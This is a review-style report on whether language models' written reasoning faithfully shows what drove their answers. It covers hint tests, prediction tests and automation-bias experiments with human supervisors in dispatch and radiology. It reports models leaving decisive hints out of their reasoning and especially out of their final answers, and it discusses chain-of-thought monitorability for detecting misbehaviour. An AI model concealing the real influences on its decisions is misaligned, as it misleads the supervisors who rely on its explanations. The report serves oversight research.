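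Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Excluding a hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes this gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

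Young also scored the same runs with a keyword search, then had a panel of three other language models score the cases with no keyword match. This method gave 82.6% overall, and the two methods' results differed sharply on some hints.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
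| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the expert row probably arises because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. Young did not check either method against human labels, so the percentages are rough. The low figures for an earlier answer and an expert's opinion are still a concern for emergency work, where a form may contain an earlier call-taker's category or a paramedic's guess. If such entries sway a model in the same way, they may not appear in its reasoning.

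The final answer is less likely than the reasoning to show what influenced a decision. Young's keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A supervisor who sees only the answer and a short justification could therefore miss an influence that the model had written down in its reasoning.

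Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, so an omitted hint does not prove that the rest is invented. They took three small models' explanations that had failed the hint test and tested them in other ways. They replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, and in a separate test they made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For some models, more than half of the failed explanations they could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer. When they sampled 16 explanations per question, one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases, while the others stayed below half. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata.

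The objection is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning as invention, but it doesn't help a supervisor much. She reads one explanation, not 16, and if it omits the factor that decided the case, she checks the wrong thing, whatever researchers call the omission. The disagreement between tests is also unresolved, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes their validation as an open problem.

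There is little direct evidence from medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted reasoning steps one at a time from answers to medical multiple-choice questions. They counted a step as a cause only if the answer changed without it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which evaluates models on 150 medical exam questions, warns that accuracy is a misleading sign of faithfulness. It compares such models to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in the exam but could miss a patient whose confusion has another cause.

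In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested only whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored high on both. But a model may have reached its answer in a different way from the one it wrote down, and Emmons and colleagues do not offer their measure as a replacement for stress tests. More capable models are not necessarily easier to monitor either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

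### Predicting the next decision

Hint tests become less informative as newer models stop following the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. In its main example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers, although their records differ only in age. Age must have made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

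They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on health, business and ethics, and had 18 models answer and explain. Five language models then predicted each answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

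If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation cuts their errors by 30% (0.09 ÷ 0.30). The 18 models' explanations cut errors by 11% to 37%.

This is better than the hint tests might suggest, but much of it may come from having any sensible explanation. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four men and could swerve into four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed. Mayne and colleagues caution that a good average may not be enough for safety-critical work, where the worst cases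 matter.

### Tests an organisation can run

An organisation can test a model's explanations without access to its internals. The simplest test is to change the input that the explanation names as decisive and see whether the output changes. For a heat map, the tester covers the highlighted region. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe the reverse check, in which removing the parts marked as least relevant should leave the output unchanged.

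Suppose a triage system receives a call about a 58-year-old man with chest discomfort. It recommends Priority 3 (an ambulance within two hours) and gives the reason "Breathing rate is normal (16 per minute)." The ambulance service runs variations of the call on an offline copy of the system, repeating each one 20 times because the output may differ between runs.

| Version of the call | Priority 3 in how many of 20 runs |
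|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Breathing rate 30 instead of 16 | 19 |
| Breathing rate 30, and pulse 125 instead of 84 | 18 |
| Age 78 instead of 58 | 20 |
| No history of anxiety | 2 |

The explanation fails the test because nearly doubling the breathing rate hardly changes the recommendation, while removing an old note about anxiety almost always raises the priority. A dispatcher who trusted the explanation would ask the caller about the man's breathing, hear that it was normal, and leave him to wait. She should have considered whether a history of anxiety is a good reason to discount chest pain.

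The version with two changes is needed because either of two inputs may be enough to keep a decision in place. If a normal pulse alone were enough for Priority 3, changing the breathing rate would not alter the decision, even if normal breathing was a genuine reason for it. The altered call also has to be realistic. A breathing rate of 30 makes little sense if the notes describe the patient as chatting comfortably, and the system may react to the contradiction. To avoid this, testers can look for pairs of real calls that differ in only one or two respects, as Mayne and colleagues did with their datasets.

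Testing a single call reveals little about the system in general, so the service should repeat the test on a large sample of past calls, including many where the recommendation was wrong. Even if 200 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

The prediction test also works with people. The service shows dispatchers a past call and the system's recommendation, gives the explanation to only half of them, and asks everyone to predict what the system will recommend, right or wrong, for a similar call. If the system is usually right, dispatchers can predict its output from their own medical knowledge, so the sample again needs cases where it errs.

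The service should record confidence as well as accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the next question, but some persuasive but irrelevant details led volunteers to abandon correct predictions. An explanation such as "breathing rate below 20" is therefore easier to test than "breathing is normal", and probably more useful.

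If explanations fail these tests, the service can remove them or label them more accurately. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The service also has to repeat the tests after every update, since a result for one model may not hold for its successor. In Young's experiment, two DeepSeek models differed by 15 percentage points in how often they acknowledged a hint.

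## Does seeing the reasoning help supervisors catch mistakes?

People who can see an automated aid's reasoning usually make better decisions with it, but mostly because they accept more of its good advice. The evidence that they catch more of its mistakes is much weaker. Much of this evidence comes from experiments in which students choose between two uncrewed vehicles on the advice of an aid that is sometimes wrong. These aids are simple programs whose displays show what they actually calculated, so the experiments test only the effects of truthful displays.

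### Sensitivity and bias

A supervisor can raise her correct rejection rate by rejecting more recommendations overall, and her hit rate by accepting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates a supervisor's overall tendency to accept or reject from her ability to tell good advice from bad. It assumes that she forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is. Correct recommendations tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves. She accepts any recommendation that looks sounder than some threshold.

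Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Here F is the share of wrong recommendations that the supervisor accepts, or 1 minus the correct rejection rate.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the supervisor accepts wrong recommendations as often as correct ones. A negative c means she leans towards agreeing.

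Suppose one supervisor accepts 84% of correct recommendations and rejects 84% of wrong ones. Her sensitivity (d′) is 2 and her response bias (c) is 0. A colleague accepts 98% of correct recommendations but rejects only 50% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.05 and a c of about −1.03. The colleague has slightly higher sensitivity but lets through about three times as many mistakes. A rise in d′ therefore doesn't show that a supervisor catches more mistakes.

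### What the reviews found

On balance, the 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues support transparency. In three of the experiments where participants judged proposals, transparency made them better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. In another, it had no effect. Effects on speed were mixed, and only two experiments found that transparency increased mental workload. But samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and in 12 of the experiments the participants were not experts in the work they were simulating.

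The least favourable result came from the licensed operators in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. When separate displays showed them what an automated agent was doing as it started up a simulated nuclear plant, they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked it less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant.

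Meta-analyses have not settled the question. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, found that transparency improved accuracy and speed, but it is less clear by how much. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, call the effect on accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another. They add that transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a separate analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

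### Two hundred missions with an imperfect aid

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, reported hits and correct rejections separately, so their experiment shows where the improvement comes from. They used the same vehicle task as the later experiments on self-selected transparency. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions, with 25 seconds in each to accept the vehicle the aid recommended or choose the other. The aid was right in 75% of missions. Participants knew that it was only "reasonably reliable", and after each mission they learned whether it had been right.

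Each participant completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a detailed one. Both displays included a map with symbols for conditions such as rain, and showed the size of each condition's effect. The detailed display added graphs of how the aid had scored the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and ease of detection.

Suppose vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 24, but rain on the first vehicle's route adds 10 minutes. If the aid leaves out the rain, it may recommend vehicle 1. On the detailed display, the bar for vehicle 1 shows 20 minutes with no rain symbol above it, although the map shows rain on the route. In other missions the aid included the rain but added the wrong number of minutes, so the symbol appeared with the wrong figure. On the basic display, participants could find either error only by doing the calculation themselves.

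In a tenth of the missions where the aid recommended the right vehicle, it had still made one of these errors, but the error was too small to change the recommendation. Participants therefore could not simply reject every recommendation with a fault in the graph. They had to judge whether the fault mattered, as a supervisor would in practice.

The detailed display raised the average hit rate from 86% to 91%. The original article swapped these two figures in one table, and *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) fixed the error. The correct rejection rate rose from 72% to 73%, which was not statistically significant. Given the number of participants and the spread of their scores, a true rise in this rate of more than about six percentage points is unlikely.

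Average sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and the response criterion (c) went from −0.25 to −0.39, so participants also leaned further towards agreeing. (Calculating d′ from the average hit and correct rejection rates, instead of averaging individual d′ scores, gives slightly lower values of 1.66 and 1.95.) Correct decisions took 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and participants reported a lower workload and more trust in the aid.

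In these results, participants were better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, but they were also more inclined to agree. If they had gained the same sensitivity without the shift in bias, the average rates imply that they would have rejected about 77% of the wrong recommendations and accepted 89% of the correct ones. Instead, they accepted more of the correct recommendations but rejected no more of the wrong ones.

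### What changes in a hundred decisions

The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of decisions. In 100 missions, the aid gave 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones.

| Outcome per 100 decisions | Basic display | Detailed display | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 64.5 | 68.25 | +3.75 |
| Good advice wrongly rejected | 10.5 | 6.75 | −3.75 |
| Bad advice rejected | 18 | 18.25 | +0.25 |
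| Bad advice wrongly accepted | 7 | 6.75 | −0.25 |
| All errors | 17.5 | 13.5 | −4 |

The detailed display helped participants mainly by stopping them from rejecting good advice, and it rarely helped them catch the aid's mistakes. In every 400 decisions, it prevented 16 errors, of which 15 were rejections of good advice and only one was acceptance of a wrong recommendation.

The improvement is still valuable. During training, participants chose the right vehicle without any aid in about 83% of missions. They were right in 82.5% with the basic display, so the aid apparently added nothing, and in 86.5% with the detailed display. The comparison is rough because the training consisted of only 20 missions and participants had less practice then. But it suggests that people who are better at the task than their aid may need to see its reasoning to benefit from its advice.

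If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the detailed display reduces total harm by 23%. If a wrongly accepted recommendation does ten times as much harm as a wrongly rejected one, total harm falls by only 8%, from 80.5 units to 74.25. The display's proportional benefit therefore shrinks as missed mistakes become more harmful relative to wrongful rejections.

Leaning towards agreement was not irrational in this experiment. In signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises expected harm is

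c = ln[k × (1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

Here p is the share of recommendations that are correct, and k is the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the harm from rejecting a correct one. With p at 0.75, k at 1 and d′ at 1.95, the best c is −0.56, so participants would have made slightly more correct decisions if they had accepted recommendations even more readily.

The answer changes when missed mistakes do more harm. With k at 10, the best threshold c is about +0.62. A supervisor with the same sensitivity would then reject 94% of wrong recommendations, but also 36% of correct ones. Total harm would be about 41 units, compared with 74.25 at the threshold participants used and about 49 with the basic display at its own best threshold. The better sensitivity would then cut harm by about 17% instead of 8%, but only if supervisors use what they see to reject more advice. These figures depend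 on the bell-curve model and on rejection doing little harm, which isn't the case when it delays an ambulance.

### Other vehicle experiments

A more reliable aid doesn't solve the problem. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people an aid that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. Every participant saw which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and the final scores, and half also saw how the aid had calculated those scores. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate, and a response counted as a hit only if both answers were right.

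Seeing the calculation raised the share of correct recommendations that participants accepted from 88% to 94%. It helped most with the less reliable aid, whose good advice participants would otherwise have rejected more often. It had no significant overall effect on how often they rejected wrong recommendations. Participants who saw the calculation rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65%-reliable aid, but only 65% of those from the 90%-reliable aid. Seeing the calculation made almost no difference with the 90%-reliable aid, since participants who did not see it rejected 67%.

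The contrast between 76% and 65% is tentative, because the broader test of whether reliability and transparency interact found no significant interaction, but it fits the automation conundrum. Participants also made correct decisions fastest with the reliable aid and the fullest display, so Gegoff and colleagues suspected that participants examined the reasoning less closely. The researchers could not tell whether participants had skipped the reasoning or looked at it without understanding it.

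One experiment may even have found that transparency does harm. Tatasciore and colleagues report that a 2021 study of vehicle management, led by Adella Bhaskara, found more automation bias, fewer correct rejections and lower sensitivity with increased transparency. But van de Merwe and colleagues, who cite the same study, write that no study in their review found worse decision accuracy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the result is a warning that transparency can do harm, but doesn't establish that it does.

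Later experiments with the vehicle task had mixed results on whether transparency improves accuracy. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), the more transparent display did not affect accuracy, and participants checked the aid's advice less often when using it. They were better at rejecting wrong advice in high-risk missions, but they also checked advice more often in those missions and reported a higher workload. The fixed detailed display also did not improve accuracy in the 2025 experiments on self-selected transparency. But when Tatasciore and colleagues combined those results with their group's earlier work, they found that transparency improved accuracy overall.

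A more transparent display improved accuracy in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, where participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and increased workload, and the more transparent display did not offset these effects. Teams that introduce such a display should therefore not assume they can also shorten decision times.

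Part of the disagreement may come from differences between people. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency improved accuracy only for participants with better control of their attention. An average can hide the fact that a display helps some supervisors and does nothing for others, so an organisation testing a display should look at individual results. Instructions may not remove these differences. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy, although the transparent display did.

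### When people did catch more mistakes

The clearest evidence that seeing the reasoning helps supervisors catch mistakes comes from a study by Mercado and colleagues, which Bhaskara describes in the 2017 review. Participants directed uninhabited vehicles and chose between two plans, one of which an automated agent recommended. They rejected about 55% of the wrong recommendations when they saw only the basic plan, 67% when the display added the agent's reasoning, and 81% when it also stated what the agent was uncertain about. They accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations with the basic plan, 87% with the reasoning, and 89% with the uncertainty added, so the information about uncertainty helped mainly with catching mistakes.

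The uncertainty information gave participants something specific to question, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, which may explain why they rejected more of the bad plans. They also started from a lower correct rejection rate than Tatasciore and colleagues' participants, so they had more room to improve. But adding detail can also undo a benefit, as showing the report's age did in the convoy study.

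Explaining the system beforehand may also help. Pharmer and colleagues ran a ship simulation in which 72 students received advice on which way to turn to avoid a collision. The students were told in advance that the aid considered the rules of navigation as well as safety and efficiency. They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in an earlier experiment in which the aid ignored the rules. They also followed its correct advice more often when it went against the usual rule of turning right. However, the aid differed between the two experiments as well as the instructions, and the 68% was based on only four wrong recommendations per person.

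### Confidence scores

In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether a general confidence score, which may be simpler than showing the reasoning, helps supervisors know when to be careful. About half of the participants saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that this meant 90% or 60%. The scores were accurate, but these participants made no better decisions overall than those who saw no scores.

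Participants did pay attention to the aid's confidence scores. They rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations when its confidence was moderate, but only 64% when its confidence was high. Their hit rate rose from 87% to 91%, and sensitivity did not change significantly. The scores affected how willing participants were to agree, but did not make them better at telling which recommendations were wrong. The detailed display did not change this pattern, although the researchers had hoped that a low score would prompt participants to examine the reasoning.

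Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But in that study the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so, although this meant also rejecting correct advice.

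In a second ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues tested the effect of showing 56 students the aid's confidence as a percentage. The aid gave wrong advice in eight of the 32 encounters that required a turn. Students who saw its confidence followed the wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who did not. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points less compliance with wrong advice to about 26 points more. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether confidence scores do harm.

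The percentages were also not very informative, as a comparison with the aid's real accuracy shows.

| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence displayed | Aid actually correct | Students followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The displayed confidence varied by 15 points at most, while the aid's accuracy varied by about 41 points. The last column covers both groups, so it includes students who didn't see the scores. Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned, from feedback, that the aid made more mistakes in difficult encounters. A score with a wider range might have given them more information. The experiment is weak evidence about reasoning displays because it tested a number shown beside the advice, not the reasoning behind it.

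### From the laboratory to the control room

Several features of the vehicle experiments probably make mistakes easier to catch than they would be at work. Participants had a single task and about two hours of training and practice. Everything they needed to check the advice was on one screen, including the rain that the aid had not accounted for, whereas a dispatcher may have no independent sign that a road has reopened. Participants also learned after every mission whether the aid had been wrong, but a radiologist may hear about a missed bleed only days later, or never.

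The displays were also truthful, whereas an unfaithful explanation might include a factor that the model had not used, so the supervisor would find nothing missing. The correct rejection rate of 73% is therefore weak evidence of how well supervisors would do with a language model's written reasoning.

Transparency probably helps experts more, because they have more knowledge to compare the display with. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in realistic simulators have generally found transparency helpful. But experts often watch a system and intervene when necessary instead of judging one proposal at a time. Some of these studies, such as the one with ship navigators, also measured how well people understood the system, not how many mistakes they caught.

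Direct evidence from professional work is also hard to collect, because good systems make few mistakes. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new display raises its correct rejection rate from 72% to 80%. It needs about 440 wrong recommendations with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. For each display, that takes fewer than 1,800 decisions if the aid errs in a quarter of cases, but about 44,000 if it errs in 1%. This is one reason Tatasciore and colleagues used an aid that was wrong so often, which gave their participants far more practice at catching mistakes than most supervisors will get.

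## Why supervisors accept visible mistakes, and what makes them check

Participants in the vehicle experiments accepted about a quarter of the aid's wrong recommendations, even when the display showed what the aid had left out. Experiments on other tasks suggest four causes: the influence of the advice itself, too much information, convincing explanations, and mistakes so rare that looking for them seems a waste of time.

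### The influence of a suggestion

Automation bias can mislead even specialists doing their own job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system look credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

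| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping. An incorrect rating also doesn't prove that the radiologist accepted the suggestion, because she could have rejected it and still picked the wrong category. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how many mistakes they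 would accept in a real clinic.

The display also included a heat map of the supposed analysis, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The heat map did not prevent the errors, but no comparison group worked without it, so it is unclear whether it made them more or less common.

Two smaller studies did compare aided with unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each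 group contributed only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without, so the protection that experience seems to give is uncertain.

The other study, which Sánchez describes, tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. A missing prompt is harder to question than a wrong one, because the reader sees nothing on the screen to check.

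Radiologists can still do better with AI overall. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. A hospital can benefit from such a system even if its radiologists are worse at finding the cancers that the system misses.

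### Too much to read

Showing people how a model works can make them less likely to correct it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two factors for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

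The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Some participants could see the amounts the model added, including those that caused the mistake. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

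Participants who saw the two-factor model understood it well enough to predict its output better than any other group, but they were no better at spotting when it was wrong. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who could not see inside the eight-factor model, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. Participants who saw all eight amounts did worst on ordinary apartments.

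Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The numbers may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, or the procedure may have been at fault. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, and this guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. Those who understood the model guessed high, which could have raised their own estimates. The fourth experiment left out this guess and the harm remained, so the procedure was not the only cause.

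The participants were not property experts, and pricing an apartment is not a safety-critical decision. But a dispatcher could make the same kind of mistake, checking a system's travel times and crew availability while overlooking that the caller is on an island.

The US Army's RoboLeader experiments tested how showing an agent's reasoning affects people who also have other work to do. RoboLeader is the software agent from the convoy study, in which giving a reason made participants less complacent but adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes that experiment and a second one. In the first, 60 participants supervised three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. RoboLeader's route changes were right 66% of the time, and participants knew nothing about the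 alternative route.

In the second experiment, the map also showed possible hazards on the alternative route. With this information, seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the age of the report still seemed to do harm, since participants who saw it decided faster and did worse. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving supervisors more information about their surroundings may offset some of the damage from badly chosen explanations. A dispatch centre might therefore benefit more from a current road map than from seeing more of the system's reasoning.

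### Explanations that persuade

A fluent explanation can make a recommendation seem already checked. Sánchez argues that explanations generated after the output may raise clinicians' trust without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but calls this a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. The argument is consistent with the experiment in which explanations made volunteers much more confident about predicting GPT-4's answers but hardly more accurate.

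Training in how AI works may not be enough to stop people from accepting its mistakes. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians could consult a language model's suggestions while working through six written cases. In three of the cases, one group received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions, although everyone had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the damage. It also didn't test whether the wording of the suggestions mattered, or whether a bare wrong answer would have misled the physicians just as much.

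Both humans and machines can make persuasive mistakes. Sánchez describes another experiment where the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people followed predictions labelled "Human Expert" about as closely as those labelled "Model".

People may also say they trust a model more without relying on it more. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-factor model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than those with the hidden eight-factor model. But they followed it no more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. So a survey of supervisors' trust is a poor substitute for recording which decisions they accept.

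### Rare errors

People have little reason to check other sources of information when an aid is usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

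Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges and map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the real figure was 94%. Lowering supervisors' opinion of a system may therefore not be enough to make them check it. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (88.7 out of 100, compared with 83.7), so removing it would have done more harm than good.

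Boredom, which Endsley lists among the causes of the automation conundrum, makes this worse. Wright and colleagues dismissed three of the 76 people they recruited for the first convoy experiment because they fell asleep, even though the agent was wrong a third of the time and they had threats to look for.

### When checking is worth the effort

These causes all involve the work of checking. An explanation helps a supervisor catch mistakes when checking it takes less time and effort than making the decision from scratch. If it takes as much, she might as well ignore the explanation, and if she lacks the time to decide again, she has to accept or reject the advice on trust.

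A simple calculation shows how this depends on the error rate. Suppose a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, a check catches a share *s* of the mistakes, and each mistake that gets through does harm *L*. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if its cost *c* satisfies

c < e × s × L

Suppose an organisation would give 100 hours of staff time to prevent one mistake, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. If the system errs once in 100 decisions, a check is worth up to 48 minutes. If it errs once in 10,000, a check is worth up to 29 seconds. At that lower error rate, a supervisor who needs three minutes to redo the decision should accept the advice, but a ten-second check of an explanation is still worthwhile.

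If the explanation is unfaithful and checking it catches only 10% of mistakes, the check is worth less than four seconds, so even the ten-second check takes too long. In practice, supervisors may check less than the calculation justifies, because every check takes effort and they very rarely see the benefit.

Sánchez argues that AI has helped doctors more with images than with diagnosis because its work on images is easier to check. A doctor can look at a spot the software marks on a scan, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. In a trial with 50 physicians, the median score on complex written cases was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez offers the hypothesis that the physicians could not tell when the model was right, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

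Skitka's results are hard to explain by the effort of checking alone. Her students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The joystick task needed constant attention, which probably made glancing away harder than it sounds. But making checking easy is clearly not enough, because something also has to prompt the supervisor to check.

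### Remedies and what they cost

Several remedies are meant to supply that prompt or make checking easier. The times below are rough estimates for a shift with 100 recommendations, assuming that deciding without the system takes a minute and that one case in ten is unusual.

| Remedy | Extra work | Extra time per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice, in every case | 60 seconds × 100 | 100 minutes |
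| Decide first in unusual cases only | 60 seconds × 10 | 10 minutes |
| Warn the supervisor about unusual cases | 10 seconds × 10 | Under 2 minutes |
| Enforce a pause before acceptance | 10 seconds × 100 | 17 minutes |
| Show evidence for and against each option | 60 words × 100 | 25 minutes |
| Practise on past failures | 1 hour a month, over 20 shifts | 3 minutes |
| Plant test errors | 60 seconds × 2 | 2 minutes |

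Deciding first makes the supervisor examine the case before the advice can influence her. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before learning that there would be a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. Unlike in the earlier experiments, participants who saw the model's workings corrected its large mistakes about as well as those who did not. This evidence for deciding first is encouraging but indirect, because everyone in the third experiment decided first and the earlier experiments also differed in other ways.

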